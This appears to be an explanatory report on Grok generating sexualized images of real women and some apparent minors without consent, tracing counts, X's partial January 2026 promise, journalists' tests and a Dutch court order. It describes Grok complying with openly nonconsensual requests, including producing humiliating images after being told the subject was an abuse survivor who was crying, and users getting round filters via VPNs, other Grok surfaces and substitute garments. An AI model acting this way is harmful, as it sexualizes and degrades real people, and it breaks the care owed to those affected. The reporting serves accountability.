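# NBC News's April 2026 investigation of sexualized images made by Grok without consent

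## Grok, the flood of sexualized images in January 2026, and the promise to stop it

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions and can make and edit pictures and short videos. The American company xAI develops it, and many people use it on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. Around New Year 2026, users of X had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women, and of some children, into sexualized images, often without the consent of the people shown. Outside researchers put the number of images in the millions. On 14 January X promised to stop it. On 14 April the American news organisation NBC News reported that Grok was still making such images and videos of real women, and that its journalists had found dozens of them posted publicly on X in the previous month. How far this breaks the promise depends on the wording of X's January statement, which was narrower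 than this summary suggests.

### Who makes Grok, and where people use it

Musk bought Twitter for about $44 billion in late 2022. He founded xAI in March 2023 and announced Twitter's new name, X, that July. xAI released Grok in November. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection lawsuit against X, xAI and Musk's rocket company SpaceX, sets out this history. Much of what the city says about the companies' conduct is allegation, but the corporate dates are uncontroversial.

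In March 2025 Musk combined X and xAI. Baltimore describes the deal as xAI buying X for shares worth about $33 billion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes two sister companies under one holding company. SpaceX became the parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026, and xAI has since also used the name SpaceXAI. Because X runs the network and xAI runs the chatbot, a promise from X about its network does not necessarily cover everything xAI sells.

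Who can see a picture made by Grok depends on where the user asks for it. On X, users can tag the Grok account in a thread, and it replies there with any picture it makes, which everyone who can see the thread can also see. X also has a Grok tab for private exchanges with the chatbot, and xAI runs a separate Grok app and website outside X. Pictures from the tab, the app or the website stay private unless the user shares a link, according to the Canadian office.

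In August 2024 the Grok tab got an image generator built by another company. That December xAI replaced it with its own model, Aurora, which it also added to the app and website. In March 2025 the Grok account became able to make images, and about a month later it could edit existing ones. This last change mattered most in January, because it let a stranger write a short reply under a woman's photograph and have an altered version appear under her own post.

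In the summer of 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, an image and video generator. (The Canadian office dates the change to July; Baltimore dates the launch to 4 August.) Grok Imagine was better at preserving a person's face when editing a photograph, which helps with retouching but also makes fakes convincing. In the Grok app, it could turn a still photo into a clip of six to fifteen seconds with sound (image-to-video). It also had a "spicy" mode for adult content, including full nudity, though xAI's rules forbade users to depict real people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner".

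On 23 and 24 December, xAI rolled out an "Edit image" button on pictures across X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X. The person who had posted the original had no say in whether it was edited.

### What the words mean

A sexualized image presents a person sexually through clothing, pose or movement, whether or not it shows nudity. Explicit images are the subset that show nudity or a sexual act. An image altered to put a clothed woman in a bikini is sexualized but not explicit, and a great many of the January images were like this. Press reports often call both kinds "deepfakes", a loose term for realistic fake images of real people.

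An image is nonconsensual if the real person shown did not agree to its being made or shared. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that studies platforms and algorithms, argues that laws limited to explicit images miss much of the harm, and gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A researcher who has only the picture can judge whether it is sexualized but usually cannot tell whether the person shown agreed to it, and this limits all the counts below.

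### How the requests spread

Accounts differ on when the trend began. Baltimore alleges that such output began to rise in August 2025, when Grok's image tools became free for all users, and rose sharply after a new version of Grok was released in November. Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026), a running timeline for the technology site Futurism, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day that dates the turning point to 20 to 22 December, when more users found that Grok would make the clothing in a picture progressively more revealing. The companies told the Canadian office that they became aware of the problem on 28 December.

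Musk joined in on 31 December, sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that the Grok account published 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts. It published more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. The timing doesn't prove that Musk caused the jump, since the new button was a week old and the trend was already growing, but he has an enormous audience and the rise was very steep.

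*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the images, gives the best picture of how the requests worked. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95 percent of all the posts were replies, and in 97.5 percent of cases the person calling on Grok had not written the post above. These two figures cover every kind of request, including fact checks, so they show how people generally used Grok on X, not what share of the images were nonconsensual. Where an image requester's profile picture showed a face, software classified it as male 83 percent of the time. Only about 30 percent of the profiles showed a face, and Bouchaud acknowledges that the method is crude, though first names gave almost the same split.

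Some of the threads Bouchaud examined by hand began with a teenager, usually a girl, asking Grok for a harmless picture of herself. Other users then asked for sexualized versions in the replies, and Grok made them.

xAI and X told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had purposely got round the safeguards by using innocent-looking words to obtain explicit images. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Both can be true, because the companies were talking about explicit images and AI Forensics mostly about people in bikinis and underwear. But the companies' account is a weak explanation for the flood as a whole, because a few people hunting for loopholes would not produce the pattern in Bouchaud's sample. Some 8,500 different users had asked for its 20,000 images, and about half of those images showed people in very little clothing.

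The women in the images often found out from their own notifications. Conger and colleagues quote one who wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualized picture of herself on 5 January. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said publicly that users had repeatedly targeted her and that one of the altered photographs had been taken when she was 14. She sued xAI on 15 January.

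### Counting the images

Almost everything written about Grok since then, including lawsuits and official findings, uses four counts of sexualized images from these weeks. The counts range from a share of a sample to a total in the millions, and people often quote them side by side even though they measure different things.

The earliest analysis is Bouchaud's. Besides the posts, AI Forensics gathered 20,000 images that the Grok account had made between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. It had one of Google's Gemini models judge whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent sex and age, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The model classified 53 percent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of the people in those images as women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. Bouchaud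 did not estimate a total for X and warned against generalising beyond the sample.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher of social media and deepfakes, found that over 24 hours, from 5 to 6 January, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", meaning that they undressed someone. Bloomberg first reported the figure, which was then widely repeated. Later that month, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI, and the Illinois Attorney General's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), gave the figure as a count of "sexually suggestive" images. The rate comes from a single day in the middle of the surge, so it would be a mistake to use it to calculate a total for several weeks.

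Both large totals were published on 22 January. Conger and colleagues got their count of 4.4 million images over the nine days from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of those images, from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models, one to identify pictures containing women and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual. They also checked a selection by eye. By what they call a conservative estimate, 41 percent were sexualized images of women. Applying that share to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million.

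The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse and that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with certain sexual effects added. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images qualified, or 65 percent, and that scaling this share to about 4.6 million images gives 3,002,712. The method is only precise enough to support an estimate of about three million.

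The Times's estimate of 1.8 million and the Center's of three million differ because they counted different things. The Times counted only women and settled doubtful cases in favor of a lower count, while the Center counted everybody and treated swimwear alone as enough to qualify. The different periods explain very little of the gap. Two extra days in late December added only about 200,000 images to the total, and applying the Times's 41 percent to the Center's 4.6 million still gives only 1.9 million. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because the Center's 65 percent came from 20,000 random images and should be accurate to within a percentage point.

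Bouchaud's sample allows a rough check of the Times's 41 percent figure. If 53 percent of images showed someone in minimal attire and 81 percent of those people were women, then women in minimal attire appeared in about 43 percent of all images. The two figures are close even though the teams used different software and studied images from almost entirely different weeks.

The totals also look closer as hourly rates. The Center's figure comes to about 11,400 images an hour over its eleven days and the Times's to about 8,300 over its nine, compared with Oh's 6,700 on her one day. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much in deciding which images count as sexualized. There is good evidence that Grok published sexualized images by the million within two weeks.

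The numbers for children are much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images in its sample that seemed to show children, and scaled them up to 23,338. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. That range doesn't account for errors in judging age, and it may be hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a synthetic picture. AI Forensics reported that 2 percent of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes children in ordinary clothes, though some later accounts treat it as a count of sexualized minors. Bouchaud went through that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. A few of the children in Grok's pictures looked younger than five.

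None of the four is a count of nonconsensual images. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests and did not try to determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the images will have shown invented people, or users who wanted a picture of themselves. The picture of Musk in a bikini, which delighted him, would qualify under the Center's definition. Nobody has established how many of the images were harmless in this way.

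The counts are too low in another respect, since they cover only what Grok published on X. They leave out material that people made in the Grok tab, the app or the website and kept private, which was often worse. AI Forensics also analysed about two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. When the Canadian office asked xAI how many harmful images the app and website had produced, the company said it had no reliable way to tell.

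Conger and colleagues compare the surge to Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but those were sexual videos, and many of Grok's images were single pictures of someone in a bikini. Grok differed most in distribution, because it showed the images to a woman's own followers within seconds, without their having to visit a special website.

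### From a warning to a paywall

The first apology came from the Grok chatbot's account, for an image of 28 December that showed two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. The account also wrote that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, published by the German broadcaster DW on 3 January. The chatbot generated these posts in a thread, and neither X nor xAI had to stand by them, but several news stories treated such posts as company statements.

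Musk's first reaction, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. The next day he warned that people who made illegal material with Grok would be treated just like people who uploaded it. X's Safety account repeated the warning almost word for word and added that X removes illegal material, suspends accounts and works with the police. Neither announced any change to Grok. The warning applied only to illegal content, which in many countries would not have included a picture of a stranger in a bikini. It also put the blame on the person typing the request, a position the companies held to later, when they told the Canadian office that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate.

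The first restriction came within a week of Musk's warning. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that users who asked the Grok account for a picture on Friday 9 January were told they needed a paid subscription. The New York Times and the Canadian office date the change to the 8th. The restriction applied only to requests made in public replies to the account. According to TechSpot (2026), free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or in X's mobile app by pressing and holding an image, and the separate Grok app had not changed. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that X had simply turned the making of unlawful images "into a premium service".

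That was a fair description of the announcement, but payment may not have been the only new barrier. Verified users had made 22 percent of the account's images before the change and made practically all of them afterwards. According to AI Forensics, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. If only payment had changed, one would expect fewer images but roughly the same mix of content. The drop is consistent with xAI's later statement to the Canadian office that on 8 January it had also begun blocking the Grok account from answering requests for sexualized images of identifiable people. Another possible explanation is that the users willing to pay wanted different pictures. Either way, most of the drop came before the promise, and the share was still several percent on the eve of it.

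The Canadian office thought the companies had responded too slowly. They started their crisis procedure on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce technical measures. They had told the office that two filters were in place all along: a prompt filter, which checks the request before Grok generates anything, and an output check, which examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The office said that millions of images showed these safeguards were insufficient.

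### The January promise

By mid-January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He also invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation and reply with the results.

Musk's statement about minors covers only nudity and what he himself knew. The 101 images in the Center's sample and the 30 that Bouchaud picked out were sexualized images of people who looked like minors, mostly in swimwear or similar clothing, so they don't directly contradict him. The private material is harder to square with his statement. Nearly all the conversations that AI Forensics analysed were full of nudity or sexual activity, and they included synthetic material showing people the group suspected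 of being minors, which it passed on to French regulators. Musk may not have known about this material, but his statement offered little reassurance about what Grok had produced.

A few hours later, on the evening of Wednesday 14 January in the United States, X's Safety account published the promise, though some sources date it to the 15th. The post opened with general commitments, which SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) quotes: X had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content", and would act against accounts that broke its rules. The post then set out the measures, which Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) quotes at greatest length.

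X said it had put technical measures in place to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This restriction applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers". Only paying subscribers could now create or edit any images through the account, which X said would help it hold abusers accountable. X also said it would "geoblock", or switch off by country, the generation of pictures of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" through both the Grok account and the Grok tab, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

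Set out by place, the promise looks like this:

| Where people use Grok | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Generating new images of real people in revealing clothing | Paying subscribers only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Blocked for all users | Blocked where illegal | Yes |
| Grok tab on X | No general block | Blocked where illegal | No |
| "Edit image" button on X | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
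| Grok app and website | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the most widely quoted text | No |

The central sentence of X's promise is badly written. Read literally, it could mean that Grok would refuse to edit photographs of people already wearing bikinis, and Cyber Daily understood it that way. People had been complaining all month that Grok put clothed people into bikinis, so the promise addresses their complaint only if it means Grok would stop doing that. Most readers, including the New York Times and TechSpot, took it to mean this.

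The wording also varies between sources. DW, TechSpot and The Washington Times (2026) give the central sentence as Cyber Daily does. Harrison Dupré quotes a version in which the block applies to the Grok account "on X globally" and reports that xAI, too, would geoblock such images. PBS's version lists underwear and other revealing attire as well as bikinis. The differences are small, except that a geoblock by xAI would extend the promise to the app and website, at least in countries where such images are illegal.

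X did not list the countries where it would block Grok from generating new pictures of real people in underwear. Britain was one, because a law against creating nonconsensual intimate images was about to take effect there, and TechSpot reported that users there who asked for such a picture got a refusal message. Under the terms of X's promise, users in countries without such a law could still generate these pictures. The block on editing photographs had no such exception.

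None of these measures takes consent into account. X tied the editing block to clothing and the geoblock to clothing and local law, and it never promised to check whether the person pictured had agreed. The Canadian office later found that neither company had any process for doing so. X may have chosen clothing because a machine can check it, but a person's pose or movement in a video can sexualize an image just as well, and the measures mention neither.

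The largest gap was the app and the website, where the more explicit material came from. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* called the announcement "pretty confusing" and described it as layers of limited restrictions rather than a platform-wide fix. The companies later said in submissions to the Canadian office that on 14 January they had extended the account's blocks on sexualized images of identifiable people to the Grok tab, the app and the website, for all users. X had announced nothing so broad in public, and on the morning after the promise the Associated Press found that free users could still reach the image editor through the "Edit image" button, the app and the website.

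## Tests of the new restrictions, January to March 2026

NBC News tested Grok on 9 January, within about a day of X's new paywall. The Grok account had largely stopped putting sexualized images in its public replies, but the Grok app and the private Grok tab still made them on request.

This fits the drop AI Forensics measured in the account's public output over the same few days. By the time of the January promise, the app and the tab still had to change, and most people who tested Grok over the next two months looked beyond the public account.

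### The first tests after the promise

On 16 January, two days after the promise, the Guardian reported that it could still use Grok to turn photographs of real, fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper could also post the videos on X, where it saw no sign of moderation and anyone with an account could watch them within seconds. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), a March ruling against xAI and X, quotes the article among the facts of the case.

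The Guardian's result doesn't strictly contradict the January promise, which didn't cover videos or posts on X of material made elsewhere. But the version of Grok used is unlikely to matter to a woman who finds a video on X that shows her undressing.

On Monday 26 January, CBS News tested Grok with a photograph of one of its reporters, who had consented to the test. According to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), both the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users of X altered the photograph to show the reporter in revealing swimwear. The journalists worked from a device in Britain. Grok also made the images when they used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, to repeat the test as if from Belgium and the United States.

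The British result is the most awkward for X because its block by country already applied there. Either the block sometimes failed or it didn't cover this kind of request. It is harder to tell whether the other results broke X's promise. The promise did not cover the free app. For the tests on X, CBS News does not specify whether its journalists reached Grok through the public account or the private tab, and only the public account had a worldwide block on editing.

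The reporter had consented to the pictures, but Grok had no way to detect that. In its replies, the chatbot wrote that it did not recognise the person and had therefore treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing" rather than as an edit of a real, identified individual. Such a rule would give the least protection to people who aren't famous. The replies don't establish that xAI had set one, because a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is just more generated text. The images are better evidence, and they show that nothing stopped Grok from editing a stranger's photograph.

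The European Commission opened an investigation into X on the day of the CBS test, and a spokesperson told CBS that findings like its own were "precisely why" the Commission was investigating. The investigation covered Grok within X but not the separate Grok app, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on harmful online content, applies only to platforms the Commission has designated.

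### Nine reporters and 98 requests

Reuters ran the largest of these tests and published the results on 3 February in *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked the Grok chatbot to alter the pictures to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses.

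The people in the photographs all knew about the test, but the Reuters reporters told Grok that each picture showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit. In some requests, they described the person as shy, self-conscious about their body, or a survivor of abuse. Because the reporters stated the person's objection in the request, xAI could not argue that Grok had no way to know about it, as it could have after the CBS test.

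In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, the reporters made 55 requests and Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of them, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent.

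In one exchange, a reporter's warnings did not stop Grok. The reporter, in London, uploaded a photograph of a male coworker, described him as shy, and said he would not want to see himself in swimwear. Grok made a picture of him in swimwear. The reporter then wrote that the man had been abused as a child and did not consent, and asked for something more humiliating. Grok made two more pictures. It continued to make sexualized pictures after the reporter wrote that the man had seen the earlier ones and was crying.

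The extra warnings often failed to stop Grok, but Reuters does not report how many of the unsuccessful requests carried them, so readers cannot work out whether a warning made Grok more likely to refuse. The reporters also chose their own requests, sometimes making several in one conversation, so the percentages describe these 98 attempts and not the requests of ordinary users.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy, or randomness. The samples were so small that a drop from 82 to 67 percent would happen by chance at least one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. The company did not answer when Reuters asked what it had changed.

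The second round matters more. The first began within hours of X's announcement, so xAI could have said that its engineers were still putting the new measures in place. It could no longer say that by 27 January, two weeks later. The companies also had some warning that journalists were looking, because Reuters had first asked them for comment five days earlier. In the second round, Grok still did what the reporters asked about two times in three.

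Across both rounds, Grok failed to fulfill 24 requests, but it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or made a picture of a different and apparently invented person. Substituting an invented person may have been a deliberate and sensible safeguard, but an error message could just as easily have been a real error. Working safeguards could therefore have caught a smaller share of requests than the failure rate suggests.

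Reuters gave identical or nearly identical requests to three competing chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically responded with a warning about consent. The comparison shows that chatbots could already refuse openly nonconsensual requests in January 2026. It doesn't prove that the other chatbots were hard to fool, because the reporters did not disguise what they wanted and Reuters does not say how many requests it gave the three competitors.

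The reporters deliberately did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, and Grok did not produce any. The results therefore don't show how Grok would have handled requests for explicit images. The difference between sexualized and explicit images matters legally in the United States, where the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing intimate images without consent, could apply to explicit images but might not cover an image of someone in a bikini.

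Ofcom, the British media regulator, had called X's announcement "a welcome development", and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok. They may have been right about Grok's public account, which Reuters agreed was no longer producing as many sexualized images. But the chatbot still complied with most of the nine reporters' requests. xAI's only response to them, as to CBS, was a stock reply accusing the "legacy media" of lying.

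### Did the safeguards cover men?

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a male reporter for the technology site The Verge. In the weeks after the promise of new restrictions, he uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove clothing from them. Grok did so for free in the app, through the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account.

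Engadget wrote that Grok had "maybe" stopped making such images of women. It was right to be cautious, because the Guardian had used photographs of women and at least one of the successful Reuters requests also involved a woman. Still, xAI plausibly tuned its filters mainly against the pictures that caused the scandal, which were overwhelmingly of women. If so, the Reuters figures could overstate how often Grok would have complied for a photograph of a woman, because six of the nine reporters were men and Reuters did not break down its results by sex. None of the tests made the same requests with matched photographs of men and women, which would have been an easy way to settle the question.

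The companies later argued in court that people could no longer generate images anonymously through the Grok account on X, because only paying subscribers could now do so. That may have been true of the account, but The Verge's reporter had found a way to generate images on xAI's own website without an account or identifying himself.

### Offlimits takes xAI to court

Offlimits is a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. After the "Edit image" button appeared in December, it received a surge of reports and came to think that regulators were moving too slowly for the harm being done, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop making and spreading sexual images of children and images of real people undressed without their consent. At first it got no answer.

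On 19 February Offlimits, with the support of the Dutch victims' fund Fonds Slachtofferhulp, applied to the court in Amsterdam for summary proceedings. In this type of civil case, a judge can issue binding orders within weeks based on what looks plausible, without a full examination of the evidence. The defendants were xAI; X Corp., which runs X in the United States and most of the world; and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs it in Europe.

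The companies' lawyers gave a substantive reply on 6 March, about a month after the first demand. They "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed people to generate nonconsensual intimate imagery of real, identifiable people. They wrote that xAI had had "stringent technical safeguards" in place worldwide since "at least 20 January" against generating pictures of real people in revealing attire. They said the safeguards applied to the Grok account, the Grok tab and the Grok website.

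That claim goes much further than the January promise, and journalists had already produced evidence against it. CBS ran its test six days after 20 January, and Reuters ran its second round a week after that date. Two images for every three requests is a poor result for a stringent safeguard on any reading, although the companies could reply that "intimate imagery" is a narrower term than "revealing attire" and that a safeguard can restrict something without ruling it out.

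Offlimits and the lawyers met on 9 March. Offlimits said that its own tests still produced such images but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask for the account and tool used, the exact requests, the dates and the results. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and got it to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. On 11 March it sent the lawyers this and other examples, and told them that both free and paid accounts could still easily produce illegal material. It added that Grok did not check whether the person in a photograph had consented or was an adult.

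The hearing followed on 12 March. In Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Offlimits director Robbert Hoving refers to a courtroom demonstration on 9 March. But there was no hearing that day, and the judgment describes the evidence as screenshots of what Offlimits had generated.

### xAI's defence and the judge's doubts

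xAI argued in court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not face penalties for what malicious users did with them. It is the user who makes the image, the companies said, with Grok as an instrument. They also told the judge that a guarantee of complete compliance was technically impossible.

This argument has some merit. No filter catches everything, people work hard to get around filters, and a rule that punished every failure would make it risky to offer any image editor. The argument is strongest when a determined user finds an obscure trick, and much weaker against the Reuters test, in which reporters openly stated that the person had not agreed and usually got the picture anyway, while three competitors refused. The judge did not need to decide how close to perfect a filter must be, because the companies had weakened their own case by also insisting that their safeguards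 worked.

The Amsterdam District Court began with a contradiction in the companies' position. They maintained that nobody could generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that no one could guarantee full compliance. The judge also could not see why the measures covered the Grok tab and the website but apparently not the app. The omission seems stranger because the companies told the Canadian privacy office that they had extended their blocks to the app on 14 January.

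Grok put a real man's face into a sexualized video. The companies did not dispute that it had done so without checking for consent, or that making the video involved processing the man's personal data. This was enough for the judge to treat the video, provisionally, as a breach of the man's rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The reasoning did not depend on how revealing the video was, and Offlimits did not have to show that the man had objected.

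The judgment also gives weight to the fact that Grok made the video on the same day the companies issued their categorical denial. This seems to be a mistake, since the judgment dates the denial to 6 March, three days earlier. The lawyers' letter of 9 March asked for details. The difference matters little, because a safeguard in place "as of at least 20 January" should have worked on either date.

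xAI's best piece of evidence was a rerun. Its side had repeated the requests that Offlimits used, and the Grok tab refused them. The judge found this insufficient, and that seems right. The judgment doesn't record which version of Grok Offlimits had used, so the rerun may have tested a different one. xAI could also have closed the particular hole after seeing the examples. And even without either of those, Grok's answers vary: the Reuters reporters failed to get their image about a quarter of the time from a system that was plainly willing to make such images.

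The evidence about children was weaker. Offlimits submitted pictures of an invented girl who it estimated was about 14. One was clearly sexualized but showed no explicit nudity. Because the girl did not exist, nobody could establish her age, and the judge did not decide whether the picture was illegal. The companies had again claimed more than they could support. They said they had not tested requests that gave ages under 18 because the law forbids it. That may well be a real obstacle, but without such tests they could not know that these requests always failed.

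The Amsterdam judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards were effective. This doubt counted against the defendants, rather than protecting them as it would in a criminal trial, because they claimed their measures worked and the judge had to decide whether an order was still needed. "The burden is on the company," Hoving said after the ruling.

The judge rejected the argument about malicious users for a separate reason. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the appropriate party to stop unlawful images, whoever requests them. The judge decided only whether a court may order xAI to prevent such images, not whether xAI is liable for them alongside the users who request them. Jahangir compares this to a December 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, which made online platforms responsible under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in their users' posts, and notes that the Dutch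 case goes further because Grok makes the content itself instead of hosting it.

### The order of 26 March

On 26 March the judge granted nearly everything Offlimits had asked for. The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual imagery in which people living in the Netherlands are partly or wholly undressed without their express consent. It also bans making or distributing, in the Netherlands, anything that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. The two X companies may not offer Grok on X while xAI is in breach. For X Corp., this applies only to the undressing of Dutch residents, because the judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of invented children outside the country. All three companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied and explain how.

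A company that disobeys owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. The judgment sets this limit separately for each of the three companies, so together they could owe up to €30 million, though several accounts of the case give it as a single limit. In response to the complaint about penalties, the judge said the companies would pay nothing if they had made such images impossible, as they claimed.

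The geographic reach of the order is debatable. Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so xAI can comply only by withdrawing the function everywhere. The judgment protects people living in the Netherlands and does not order a worldwide ban. But Offlimits has a point in practice, because switching the function off for Dutch users would not stop someone in another country from uploading a photograph of a Dutch woman. Unless xAI can recognise Dutch residents, it would have to block the function for everyone or risk a penalty.

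What the order prohibits also depends on whether the person consented, which X's January measures did not address. A filter that detects only bikinis would not be enough to comply.

Jahangir calls the ruling the first in Europe to impose a binding injunction on an AI image generator over nonconsensual sexualized content. The ruling took effect at once, so an appeal alone would not have suspended it. It is not publicly clear whether the companies appealed or whether any of them paid a penalty. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a later summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal bulletin, mentions neither. The companies had ten working days from receiving the judgment to explain how they were complying. If Offlimits delivered it promptly, the deadline fell around 10 April, a few days before NBC News published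 its second and larger investigation.

### What the tests could not measure

By April there was good evidence that xAI's broad claim about its safeguards was wrong, but much less evidence that X had broken its own, narrower promise. NBC and Reuters both saw Grok's public account producing fewer sexualized images. Only one test, by CBS, may have caught the account editing a real person into swimwear, and it is unclear which part of X CBS used. However, hardly anyone had tested the account systematically after 14 January, and Reuters gave no count to support its observation.

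To test Grok responsibly, CBS, Reuters and The Verge requested the images themselves and used photographs of their own staff. This also limited what the tests could show. They established what Grok would do when asked, but not how many people were still asking, whom they were targeting, or how much of the result ended up on X. AI Forensics' last figures for the account's public output dated from just before the promise. Finding out what had happened to real women since then would require looking at what users were posting.

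## What NBC News looked for and found in April 2026

For *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, published on 14 April, NBC News journalists used X's search to go through about a month of public posts. They looked for pictures that ordinary users had already obtained from Grok, not test images of colleagues who had agreed to help.

NBC News found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real women, many of them pop stars or actors. NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation and pornography, quoted the central passage in a statement the next day. Grok had edited the women into more revealing clothes, such as towels, sports bras, skintight Spider-Woman outfits and bunny costumes.

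That list doesn't include bikinis or underwear, which dominated the January images. It gives only examples, so bikinis may not have disappeared, but it is what one would expect if xAI had blocked the most notorious garments and users had switched to others. NBC News found three kinds of request that still worked.

Whether every image on the list should have been blocked depends on the wording of X's January promise, which covered "revealing clothing such as bikinis". A towel or a sports bra fits that description fairly well, but a Spider-Woman suit covers most of the body and sexualizes the wearer mainly by its fit, so X could argue that it never promised to block one.

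9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes NBC News as writing that Grok "continues to generate sexualized images of people without their consent". The lack of consent is partly an inference. It is a safe one for pop stars and actors, who are very unlikely to have given strangers on X permission to undress them, but it would be less safe for an unknown woman, who might have asked for the picture herself.

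Who posted each picture makes little difference to the woman in it, but it also affects whether the picture is evidence of a broken promise. The January editing block applied to the Grok account, so a sexualized edit in one of the account's own replies would be strong evidence. The same picture, made privately and then posted by a user, might show only that the promise did not cover that case. The figure of "dozens" covers pictures posted publicly on X and does not separate the two, so it can't be read as a count of broken promises.

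On 26 March, during the month NBC News reviewed, the Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating images that undress people who live in the Netherlands. NBC News was not checking compliance with that order, and its findings are evidence of a breach only if one of the women lived there. But they show that Grok was still making this kind of picture at about the time xAI's lawyers were describing its safeguards as stringent and worldwide.

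### What had improved

NBC News also found that the volume of sexualized images on X seemed well below January's. NCOSE's statement omits this finding, but technology sites that covered the story mostly included it. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a significant decrease, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) fairly concludes that the problem was reduced but not fully resolved.

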